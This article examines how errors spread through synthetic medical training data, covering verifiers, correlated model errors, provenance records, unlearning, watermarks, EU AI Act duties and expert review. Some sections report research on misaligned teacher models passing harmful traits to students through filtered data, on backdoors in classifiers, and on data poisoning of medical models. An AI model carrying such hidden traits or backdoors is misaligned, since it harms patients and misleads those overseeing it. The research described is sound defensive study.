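Yi and colleagues got similar results with images of handwritten digits. They trained a generator on 500 real images and retrained it 40 times, each time keeping the 10% of its images that a verifier rated most realistic for each digit. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, the best version scored 21.17, close to the 17.56 scored by a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, the images deteriorated badly.

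But the verifier behind that result was trained on 60,000 real images, 120 times as many as the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains, and with the weak ones, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. The digit experiment therefore shows how to transfer knowledge from a verifier trained on plenty of real data to a generator trained on little. A hospital with 20 patients usually has no such verifier.

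### An exact check still changes what the model practises

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also study linear regression but remove the verifier's bias. Their verifier compares each generated answer with the exact truth and accepts it if the error is at most $\delta$. The generator adds random variation of size $\tilde\sigma$ to its answers, much as a language model can give different answers to the same question.

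If the model estimates $d$ numbers from $n$ real examples, its avoidable error starts at about $d/n$. When the variation is larger than the model's typical error and the tolerance is smaller, retraining the whole model on accepted answers changes the avoidable error to about

$$\frac{d}{n}\left(\frac{\delta}{\tilde\sigma}\right)^4+\frac{d\,\delta\,\tilde\sigma}{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of generated answers. Halving the tolerance cuts the inherited error in the first term to a sixteenth. This works because some of the random variation happens to cancel the model's mistake, and the verifier keeps those answers.

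With too little variation, the benefit disappears. If $\tilde\sigma$ is smaller than $\delta$, and $\delta$ is smaller than the model's typical error, the inherited error stays at about $d/n$ however many answers the model generates. The accepted answers then come mostly from questions the model already answers well. If a model always puts the onset of a rare disease between ages 38 and 42 when it begins in infancy, an exact verifier rejects every case, so the training set contains no cases of that disease, correct or incorrect.

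Stricter checking can make a model worse when developers update only part of it, as they often do to save computing power. Errors in the frozen part remain, and a tighter tolerance leaves fewer examples for training the rest. In Sheen and Zhou's simulations, tightening the tolerance first lowered the error and then raised it.

Their results require normally distributed data, many real examples for each estimated parameter and a large accepted sample, so the formula doesn't apply directly to 20 patients. The warning about selection probably still applies, because it doesn't depend on any flaw in the verifier.

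### What a program can check in a patient record

Exact checkers are the best verifiers where they exist, as in the arithmetic and maze experiments. In a synthetic patient record, a program can check that the diagnosis comes after the birth, that the potassium level is one a living person could have, and that the units match. It will catch nearly every mistake of these kinds, but it won't catch the misdiagnosis of the hospital's patient, whose record is consistent and whose blood results resemble those of the rare disease.

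A knowledge graph can help check some of the medical claims in generated text. It stores facts as links between two concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) used one to screen text written by medical models. GPT-4 broke each passage into statements of the form "concept, relationship, concept". A second model matched the terms in each statement to the closest ones in the graph, and the program flagged statements that the graph didn't contain. The graph held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 links, which software had extracted from the medical literature.

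The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. These figures imply a precision of about 80%, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives the precision as 81.3%.) If half of the tested passages were harmful, the screen flagged about 23% of the harmless ones.

Alber and colleagues screened models' outputs rather than their training data. If the same rates held for 1,000 synthetic cases, 50 of them wrong, the screen would remove 46 of the wrong cases and about 214 of the right ones. About 0.5% of the remaining cases would be wrong. That would be a very good result if developers can easily generate more cases, but a poor one if the 214 include most of the unusual patients.

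This method treats any fact missing from its graph as false, which is risky for rare diseases. When Alber and colleagues tried another large medical database as the graph, it captured only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships. It had no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. A check based on a graph with such gaps would reject most true statements about a disease that few people have written about.

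A graph can also contain the same errors as the generator. If a reference database gives the wrong age of onset, and the developers use it both to write the cases and to check them, every case with that error will pass. The verifier needs a separate source, but for some rare diseases nearly all sources may go back to the same few case reports.

### Testing a whole collection

Statistical tests check whether a set of synthetic records resembles a set of real ones. Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes a new test for medical images, developed by Yulia Gel, a statistician at Virginia Tech, and her colleagues. The test uses topology, the mathematics of shape, to compare the structure of images. The team applied it to synthetic and real mammograms to judge whether the synthetic ones could stand in for real patients in trials of imaging devices.

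Such a test can reveal that a generator has drifted, which checking images one at a time cannot. But it compares whole collections, so a set with a few wrong diagnoses can still pass. It also needs enough real data. Suppose 70% of real patients with the disease have a fever, but only 50% of the synthetic patients do. With 20 real patients, an ordinary test would miss this difference about half the time.

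### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A second language model is a cheap verifier and can check any kind of text. Developers often choose one from another company, hoping it will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

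Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair of models from Google and Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. A more accurate verifier's remaining mistakes may therefore match the generator's more often.

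Kim and colleagues then used single models as judges, counting an answer as right if it matched the judge's own. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, because a wrong answer counted as right when the judge had given the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because their right answers counted as wrong on questions the judge got wrong.

The acceptance rate $\psi$ for such a judge is the chance that it is also wrong when the generator is wrong, times the chance that their wrong answers then match. If the judge gets half of the generator's missed questions wrong and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of that half, it accepts 30% of the generator's wrong answers, as in the common-disease example. For a rare disease, it might get 90% of the missed questions wrong and give the same wrong answer on 78% of those, which gives the 70% in the other example.

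Agreement can even be a bad sign. Suppose each of two models has a chance $a$ of being right about a case, independently of the other, and they agree on a share $c$ of the cases that both get wrong. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+(1-a)^2c}.$$

With $a=0.9$ and $c=0.6$, this is over 99%. With $a=0.3$ and the same $c$, it is 23%, below the 30% for either model alone. The models agree on the common disease more often than on the rare one, so keeping only the cases on which they agree raises the share of mistakes. Agreement helps only if $a$ is greater than $(1-a)c$. Easy questions easily meet this condition, but rare diagnoses may not.

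Errors can be even more alike in a narrow field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not always select it. The comparison slightly favors the single model, since identifying the best one requires an answer key. Still, the shared errors are a good reason not to treat 15 matching answers as 15 independent opinions.

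### True cases that look wrong

The acceptance rate for right examples, $\phi$, is an average, so it can be high even when the verifier rejects most of the unusual ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 correct cases are typical and 100 are unusual. A verifier that accepts 98% of the typical cases and 20% of the unusual ones has an overall $\phi$ of about 90%, but unusual cases fall from 10% of the correct cases to 2.2% after filtering. If a new generator reproduces that share and developers filter its output the same way, the share falls to about 0.5%.

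The digit experiment shows how this happens. Yi and colleagues kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because digits that are easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the training set. Even so, they note that the verifier disproportionately rejected the kinds of image that were harder to make. The hospital could filter each disease separately, but that wouldn't protect an unusual form of a disease unless the developers already knew to treat it as its own group.

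A filter that keeps the most typical cases, as He and colleagues' filter did with synthetic X-ray reports, removes many mistakes but also many genuine rare cases, and loosening it lets both back in. Such filtering is usually still worthwhile for a common disease, because the lost cases are a small part of what the model needs to know. For a rare disease, those cases may be the reason for generating data at all. It is therefore worth having a person review the cases a verifier rejects, and developers should measure $\phi$ separately on confirmed unusual cases, even if they have only a handful.

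### Traits that pass through clean data

Research on subliminal learning suggests that a model can pick up a trait from examples with nothing visibly wrong in them, so even a verifier that caught every mistake in single examples might not stop the trait from spreading. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them came to prefer owls too. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

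Harmful traits could also pass between models through filtered data. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), student models trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher model produced harmful output, even after researchers removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

Other groups have reproduced the basic effect but disagree about when it occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists positive results with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, a Qwen model and a Gemma model. Its title attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute training method that restricts how a model can change. Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher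 model with a preference for cats. With the most restricted form of LoRA, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when the whole model could change.

Less restricted adapters also produced strong transfer when large changes were penalised, so LoRA itself isn't the cause. Adding distinct examples strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set did not have the same result. Full training required far more data to transfer the preference to the student. This is a concern for developers because adapters, penalties and large synthetic datasets are all common choices.

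Researchers also disagree about whether teacher and student must start from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they must, and that shuffling the numbers or rewording the text in the training data destroys the signal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions in small models. They counted a student as affected if it gave the target animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

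| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median gain among those affected, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require the same starting weights, but sharing them makes a large difference. The researchers disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since nearly all of them find the strongest transfer between copies of one model.

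Some traits don't transfer even then. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student didn't pick up preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. The researchers also couldn't produce these preferences by directly adjusting the model's internal activity.

To find what carries the signal, Tang and colleagues recorded only how often the teacher started a sequence with each number, then drew new sequences at random from those frequencies. In the Pythia models, 40–92% of the transfer survived, compared with only 5–36% in the OLMo models. At least part of the signal can therefore lie in the make-up of the whole dataset. A verifier that reads one example at a time couldn't find that part, because no single number is wrong.

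None of this shows that a misdiagnosis would spread in the same way. Nature Asia (2026) notes that the traits in the *Nature* study were simple and that the mechanism is unclear. Letter counting, the skill tested in *Beyond Owls* (2026), is probably the nearest thing to medical knowledge. Researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters and had it answer ordinary instructions. A fresh copy of the same model trained on those answers got better at counting letters. A Nemotron model didn't, although it could learn the skill when taught directly.

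Self-training in a hospital would meet most of the conditions that favour transfer: the same model writes the cases and learns from them, developers often use adapters, and the synthetic cases are numerous and varied. Using a different model to write the cases should weaken transfer, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that that model would make many of the same ordinary mistakes.

*Beyond Owls* also trained a second student on the original model's answers to the same instructions, so that any difference between the two students came from the teacher's extra training. A hospital could use this design to test whether a suspect generator passes on its errors, even if every case it writes looks right. The hospital would need a version of the generator from before the error and a record of which data each version was trained on.

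## Can provenance records find and remove every copy of an error?

When someone finds an error after training, developers need to know where else the wrong data went, but often nobody has kept track. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models from two tables of patient data on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset. One table covers stroke and the other diabetes, and neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. According to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the research, the tables met none of nine provenance items in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for such models.

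The models then appeared in 86 review articles, and a medical device patent cited one of them. There was evidence that three had been used in clinical practice. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* mentions one article about a model meant for a hospital in Indonesia, and another claiming that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke.

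Gibson and his supervisor, the statistician Adrian Barnett, found thousands of duplicate patients in the tables and very few missing values, which would be odd in real records. But without a known source, nobody can correct the data or establish whether the patients are real. Some papers named a source for the stroke table anyway, variously citing clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, and health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. A made-up source is arguably worse than none, because it gives readers less reason to check.

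Researchers have defended their use of the data by citing its popularity rather than its provenance. When Gibson and Barnett raised concerns about one paper, an author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same data. Barnett describes a "laundering effect", in which a study enters a review and few readers go back to its source. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a review, lists ten studies that used Kaggle data and three that used electronic health records, though the ten may not all have used the same table. In a July 2026 preprint, researchers defended their use of the stroke table by pointing out that more than 100 articles had used it, a figure that came from Barnett's work exposing the data.

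By 10 July, journals had retracted seven of the articles. Retracting a paper doesn't remove a model from a clinic or a study from a published review. The stroke table is still online, and Kaggle told Retraction Watch that neither table breaks its terms of service.

Kaggle did remove a separate collection of supposed stroke photographs, which included celebrities and people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, without success. He then traced four of the photographs to a Canadian dental journal, which complained about copyright, and by July 2026 Kaggle had removed the collection. Its page now shows an error message with no explanation, so someone who downloaded the photographs last year would not learn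 from it that anything was wrong with them.

### What a working record contains

The hospital could avoid most of this with a spreadsheet. Suppose a language model writes 100 synthetic cases from each of the hospital's 20 patients, and the misdiagnosed patient is number 7. The record for one of the cases might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Example | Case 0731 |
| Seed example | Patient 7, diagnosis as entered in March |
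| Source | Hospital record, diagnosis made by a doctor from blood results |
| Generator and version | Case writer 1.2 |
| Prompt | Template 4: change age, weight and wording, keep the diagnosis |
| Verifier result | Passed the range and date checks |
| Reviewer | None |
| Used in | Training set 3; models 2.0 and 2.1 |

The seed entry needs a date or version because diagnoses change. Its identifier also lets developers keep a patient's variants out of the test set when that patient is in the training set. The record should include the prompt because a bad template can put the same generator error into cases from all 20 patients, and a search by patient would not reveal the connection. If a specialist approves the case, the reviewer field should give their name and what they checked. The last field needs a new entry whenever someone uses the case again.

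### Recalling one patient

A year later, a genetic test shows that patient 7 has the common disorder. The developers search for this patient and find the original record and 100 variants. The verifier had rejected 12 of the variants, so the other 88 went into training set 3, which the developers used to train models 2.0 and 2.1.

Model 2.0 had since pseudo-labelled the hospital's old records, marking 130 patients as having the rare disease. None of those records was derived from patient 7's, so the search by patient misses them. The developers have to trace the error from the patient to the variants, from the variants to the training sets and models, and from each model to everything it has labelled or generated.

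The developers can delete the 88 variants. Patient 7's real record should stay, with the corrected diagnosis, because a patient whom a doctor misdiagnosed is a particularly useful example of the common disorder. The 130 pseudo-labels are suspect, but 30 of them were right in the earlier example of self-training. The developers can set them all aside, label the patients again with a corrected model, and have someone review the cases where the label changed.

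The safest correction is to retrain from a copy of the model saved before it learned from the wrong cases. Training the existing model on correct information is riskier, as Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capital cities showed. The developers should then test the new model on whole cases resembling patient 7, and warn any clinic still using the old one.

Retraining a small classifier takes little compute, but retraining a large language model may take a lot. Developers can reduce the amount by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers, so that only the models trained on the bad data need retraining. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, note that such methods become much less efficient as the number of deletions grows. If the 88 variants are scattered at random over ten parts, all ten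 models will almost certainly need retraining. With seed identifiers, the developers could put all of a patient's variants in the same part, and a recall would then require retraining only one model.

### Finding only some of the copies

A recall with an incomplete record may leave much of the harm in place. In the earlier copying example, 100 copies of the misdiagnosed record competed with 30 similar patients who had correct labels. If there are $k$ wrong copies, the developers find a share $\alpha$ of them, and $c$ similar records are right, a model that predicts from the nearest records will estimate the chance of the rare disease at

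$$\frac{(1-\alpha)k}{(1-\alpha)k+c}.$$

The estimate starts at 77% and falls to 63% when the developers have found half of the copies and 40% when they have found 80. If doctors investigate any patient whose estimated risk exceeds 10%, they will keep investigating similar patients until the developers have found 97 of the 100 copies. If no similar patient has a correct label ($c=0$), the estimate stays at 100% until the last copy is gone. Rare diseases are closer to this case than common ones are.

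Goel and colleagues tested this problem on image classifiers. They call it corrective unlearning, which means removing bad data's influence from a trained model when developers have identified only some of the bad data. They damaged the training data in two ways. In one, they whitened a few pixels in the corner of some images and relabelled those images as a single class, so the model learned to predict that class whenever the mark appeared (a backdoor). In the other, they swapped half the labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the damaged images.

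Retraining without the known bad images is the usual gold standard, but it did nothing against the backdoor until the researchers had identified at least 80% of the marked images, which made up only 1% of the training data. With the swapped labels, retraining helped steadily as they identified more. The formula suggests this is because no undamaged image had the mark, so nothing counteracted the marked images that remained, whereas half of the cats and dogs still had the right labels. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) likewise warns that a retrained model is not a gold standard here, since unidentified bad data may remain in the training set.

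One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did remove the backdoor with only 10% of the marked images identified. It shrinks the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest. However, it also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points, and it failed completely on the swapped labels. The confusion between classes seems to have been spread over many weights, whereas the backdoor depended heavily on a few.

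A misdiagnosis looks more like the swapped labels than the backdoor, so the hospital probably can't rely on this shortcut. However, a method that pushes the model away from the wrong answer worked well on lymph-node images even when much of the bad data was unidentified, because there were two possible labels and only the right one was left. The hospital's yes-or-no model also has two labels, but the lymph-node test used a backdoor, not misdiagnoses. A model that chooses among hundreds of diseases would still have many wrong answers left.

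Goel and colleagues also assume that the identified examples are a random sample of the bad ones, which is reasonable if developers audit a random part of their data. But a hospital searching for text that resembles patient 7's record will find the closest copies first and miss the most heavily rewritten ones, so real results could be worse.

A newer approach, *Subtract the Corruption* (2025), needs no list of bad examples. It takes a small substitute dataset, deliberately mislabels it, and measures the direction in which training on it moves a model's weights. It then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. The paper also applied this to models trained on two standard image collections with no added errors, and inspected the first 64 training images in each collection whose predicted label changed. Many were probably mislabelled or ambiguous, and the rest were unusual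 examples of their class. The method might therefore help the hospital find suspicious records, but it would flag genuine rare patients along with the mistakes. The substitute labels were also wrong at random, whereas a doctor's mistakes tend to favour a particular disease.

### Where the trail breaks

Developers of language models rarely start with a clear record of where their data came from. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes heavy reuse among the datasets used to refine these models, with little entirely new data. To map part of this reuse, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, had AI agents read the papers, web pages and blog posts about 83 popular datasets, identify each one's sources, and repeat the search for every source. The resulting map contained 430 datasets and 971 links between them.

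The links revealed copying that nobody seems to have intended. In one dataset, 46.48% of the entries were redundant because the same source had entered by more than one route. Any mistake in that source would have been multiplied too. Another dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 37.95% of the questions in a mathematics test called Omni-Math, although its creators had never added the test. It inherited the questions from two other datasets, which contained 79.48% and 57.97% of them. A wrong patient case could spread the same way, and medical errors are harder to recognise than test questions.

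Rewriting breaks ordinary text searches. If a language model changes "onset at age 40" to "first symptoms appear in middle age", a search for the original phrase finds nothing. Li and colleagues argue that recorded links survive such changes, which is true as long as the rewritten case keeps its identifier. Links between whole datasets are less useful, because they show which datasets might contain the error but not which examples do. Developers would have to discard an entire dataset or search it some other way.

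Merging causes the opposite problem, because the search returns too many examples. With SMOTE, about 10% of the first round's synthetic patients descend from patient 7. If developers paired each round's synthetic patients at random to produce the next, the share with patient 7 in their ancestry would rise to 19% in the second round, 34% in the third and 57% in the fourth. Patient 7's average contribution would still be 5%. Recording how much each parent contributed would let the developers remove the most affected examples first. The output of a generative model trained on all 20 patients is harder to rank this way, because every example depends on all of them to an unknown degree. The cautious response is to retrain the generator and replace its entire output.

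A provenance record can also be complete but misleading. If an AI system drafts a clinical note and a doctor signs it unread, the note enters the hospital's files as a doctor's observation. If the hospital later uses the note as a seed example, the record will show a human source. Text should therefore be tagged as AI-generated when the system writes it.

Bought data can have the same gap at the start of its record. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't recover sources that a dataset's creators never disclosed. Their map includes only 44 science datasets, and just 16% of those datasets' links come from other science data, so developers in specialised fields depend heavily on records kept by people outside their field. The hospital can refuse to buy data without a usable record, but for a rare disease there may be only one seller.

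### What watermarks and detectors can recover

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its output. One common design for text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before each word, in a way that looks random, and makes the model slightly favour one half. Text written without the watermark should use words from the favoured half about 50% of the time. If $g$ of $T$ words come from that half, the evidence for a watermark is

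$$z=\frac{g-T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}.$$

In a 200-word note with 140 favoured words, $z$ is 5.7, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone rewrites the note and the count falls to 120, $z$ is 2.8. About one unmarked note in 350 would score at least that high, so the hospital's 50,000 old records would produce more than 100 false alarms. False alarms are more likely in short notes, and an unmarked 20-word note has about a 6% chance of containing at least 14 favoured words.

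Even a perfect watermark shows only that a particular generator wrote the text. It doesn't identify the seed patient or the prompt unless the developers encode them too. A correct case also has the same watermark as one with the wrong age of onset. A single diagnosis code or potassium value is too short to hold a watermark, so text watermarks don't help with pseudo-labels.

Detectors are designed to identify AI-written text by its style, without a key. Suppose AI systems wrote 5% of the 50,000 records, and a detector catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the human ones. If the hospital deleted every flagged record, it would remove 2,000 AI-written records and 950 human ones, and leave 500 AI-written records in place. A detector may be useful for estimating how much AI text a collection contains, but it is a poor basis for deciding which records to recall.

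The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video to mark the output in machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and the amending law published by the Council of the European Union (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the European Commission has issued guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking. This should make new AI text easier to identify, but it won't help identify unmarked text already in hospital files.

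### What the rules ask for, and when

The most relevant legal duty comes from Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers the data behind high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data governance to cover where the data comes from and steps such as labelling and cleaning. Developers must also examine possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as happens in self-training. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible", a qualification that the Commission's non-binding summary leaves out.

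Article 10 doesn't mention seed identifiers or require developers to be able to recall an example. A developer could probably describe the origin of its data in general terms and still be unable to find patient 7's variants.

It will also apply later than many hospitals may have expected. The European Parliament approved a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 16 June 2026. The final law is numbered 2026/1744 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments took effect on 27 July, less than a week before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

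| Duty | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary of training content | General-purpose models released from 2 August 2025 | On release |
| Public summary of training content | Older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |
| Article 10 | High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10 | High-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
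| High-risk rules | Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be covered only if their designs change significantly afterwards. A private clinic could therefore keep using an older diagnostic model that never has to meet Article 10. The amendments also require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit requirements such as Article 10 because product law already offers equivalent protection. This could affect medical devices, so their developers don't yet know exactly what they will have to do.

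The public summaries apply to general-purpose models, such as a language model the hospital might use to write cases, but not to the hospital's own small classifier. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires providers to state whether they trained on synthetic data generated by them or on their behalf, and to name any general-purpose models on the market that produced it. They must also give some information about any other models they used to generate it, including their own unreleased ones.

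This would help the hospital choose a verifier, because a model trained on the generator's output is likely to share its mistakes. It wouldn't help with a recall, because the template doesn't ask for individual examples or the exact mix of sources. It asks for the amount of text only as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Providers can leave out the names of private datasets bought from others if these aren't publicly known. They also don't have to report in the synthetic-data section that they used AI to clean or enrich real data, even though this can also introduce errors. The Commission designed the summaries largely to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights.

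*TRIPOD+AI statement*, by Collins, Moons and colleagues, is the main standard for published research, and the Kaggle tables failed it. It updated a 2015 reporting guideline to cover prediction models that use machine learning. Because it is guidance for authors and has no legal force, 125 studies could be published with data that met none of the nine provenance items. Gibson and colleagues want journals and data repositories to make provenance reporting compulsory.

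Guidance from medical regulators is also mostly voluntary. In 2021, the US, Canadian and British regulators jointly issued ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should keep training and test data independent, which includes not putting the same patient's data in both. To follow this principle, a hospital needs to know which rows came from which patient, and the same information would let it begin recalling erroneous data.

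## What can domain experts catch, and where should they check?

A recall can begin only after someone has found the error. Expert review is meant to catch it before training. Developers can have experts check the seed examples, before a model generates more from them, or check the generated examples.

Suppose a larger hospital has 30 confirmed patients with a rare disease, one of them misdiagnosed, and a language model writes 100 variants of each patient's record. A specialist who reads all 30 seed records will certainly read the wrong one. If the specialist instead reads 60 of the 3,000 variants, picked at random, the chance of seeing at least one variant of the wrong record is

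$$1-\left(\tfrac{29}{30}\right)^{60}\approx 87\%.$$

So even with twice as many records to read, there is a 13% chance that the specialist never sees the error. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the specialist would need to read about 89 variants. If the developers know which patient each variant came from, they can pick two variants per patient, and the 60 will always include variants of the wrong record.

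A specialist can look at an error without recognising it, and errors are easier to recognise in a seed case than in a variant generated from it. With a seed case, the specialist can call the patient back, look at the original scan or order a genetic test. A variant has no real patient to check, and the language model may have replaced the odd blood value that would have raised suspicion with a more typical one.

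The seed gate can't catch generator errors, because the specialist reads the seeds before the generator produces any variants. If 5% of the variants include a symptom the disease never causes, a random sample of 60 variants has a 95% chance of containing at least one with that error. If only 0.5% do, the chance is 26%. The hospital therefore needs both gates. It has to repeat the seed check when a patient joins the set or a diagnosis changes, and the output check whenever someone changes the generator or its prompt.

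### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the specialist reads $n$ independent cases and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. With 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore below about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the upper limit is about 1%, so a set of 3,000 could still contain about 30 wrong cases.

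A specialist who checks 300 variants of 30 patients, ten for each, has checked only 30 diagnoses, because all the variants of one patient share a diagnosis. The upper limit on how often the hospital misdiagnoses such patients is therefore about 10%. This limit matters once the hospital adds patients whose diagnoses nobody has checked. Errors introduced by the generator are usually less alike across one patient's variants. If their correlation is 0.1, the 300 variants count as about 158 independent cases, and the upper limit on the generator's error rate is roughly 1.9%.

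The rule also assumes the specialist notices every mistake. A specialist who notices only half of them can put the limit no lower than 2% after 300 clean independent cases. If the specialist never notices a certain kind of mistake, clean cases set no limit on how often it occurs, however many there are.

### Looking real is a weak test

In many review schemes, experts judge whether a case looks real. In a test of *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a system that writes case reports on rare diseases, 32 clinicians each compared five pairs of reports, one published and one generated. All had at least five years' experience reviewing case reports. Most got three or fewer pairs right, which was the threshold for failing to pick out the generated report consistently. This threshold favors the system, because a clinician who can spot the generated report 70% of the time will still get three or fewer right in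 47% of such tests.

Blinded ratings can help developers choose between generators. In *Enhancing Early Prediction of Gestational Diabetes Mellitus Through Data Augmentation*, senior obstetricians rated a mix of real and synthetic records on a scale of 1 to 4 without knowing which were which, and one generator's records scored higher on average than the other's. But passing a test of realism doesn't show that a record's diagnosis is correct, because a misdiagnosed patient's real record would pass any such test.

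### Two proposals

The Team-Implementation Multidisciplinary Approach (TIMA) involves clinicians at nearly every step. *The Cardiologist Driving Synthetic AI* (Parise, Ceravolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee of perhaps two to five clinicians who take no part in building the model. For atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the committee would include a heart-rhythm specialist, a surgeon, a general cardiologist and imaging specialists.

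The committee first reads a trial batch of synthetic records and flags whatever can't be right, such as an impossible combination of drugs. Programmers turn these objections into binding rules, for example that a patient on a breathing tube must be in intensive care. The committee then compares the new synthetic records with the originals, one variable at a time and in combination, and can require a median similarity score of at least 0.9. Finally, members judge an unlabelled mix of perhaps 100 to 200 real cases and as many synthetic ones. A larger set of about 1,000 synthetic records goes through consistency checks, such as whether every patient on blood thinners has a reason to take them.

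This process mostly checks the synthetic records. The source records get only basic quality checks, and synthetic records score well by resembling them, so reproducing a misdiagnosis from the source would help a synthetic record score well.

The rules can spread mistakes too. One example rule stops the generator from giving certain beta-blockers to patients with COPD, a chronic lung disease, because the drugs can narrow the airways. Doctors discourage the combination, but some real patients probably take it, and a model trained on these records would have no examples of them. Parise and colleagues recognise that expert supervision could produce idealised patients, and they rely on clinical guidelines and predefined rules to limit this.

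The TIMA paper presents a method and leaves measurements of its performance to later studies. It cites an earlier application in which experts took nearly 100% of the synthetic cases for real ones. The review *Synthetic artificial intelligence in cardiology* mentions high scores for coverage, novelty and coherence and calls them unlikely without the clinicians. That is an opinion, and testing it would require running the same generator with and without the committee.

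Alshreef (2026), in *An evidence informed framework for artificial intelligence in rare breast cancers*, proposes expert review before and after synthetic cases are generated. Specialists from several fields would first check each real case's diagnosis, cancer subtype and pathology. After generation, reviewers would score the synthetic cases from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (strong evidence) on technical quality, biological coherence, bias, privacy and usefulness. Two kinds of pathologist and an oncologist would judge coherence by checking whether a synthetic tumour's tissue, receptors and course fit its stated subtype. A board would then approve the data for named purposes only.

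The best part of this framework is probably its final requirement, that any improvement must hold up on real patients. The coherence score is harder to apply to the rarest subtypes, because specialists may have seen too few cases to know what a typical one looks like. The framework is one researcher's proposal, presented without a trial.

### Two systems with results

There is direct evidence for an output gate. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback* (2023), Sun, Goldgof and colleagues trained an image generator on 2,048 pictures of bone marrow cells of 16 types. A pathologist then judged 3,936 synthetic cells on features such as size, colour and the shape of the nucleus, and rejected 2,452 of them (62%). The researchers trained a second model to predict these verdicts and used it to retrain the generator. A pathologist judged 75% of 400 new images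 from the retrained generator plausible, compared with 21% of 400 images from the original.

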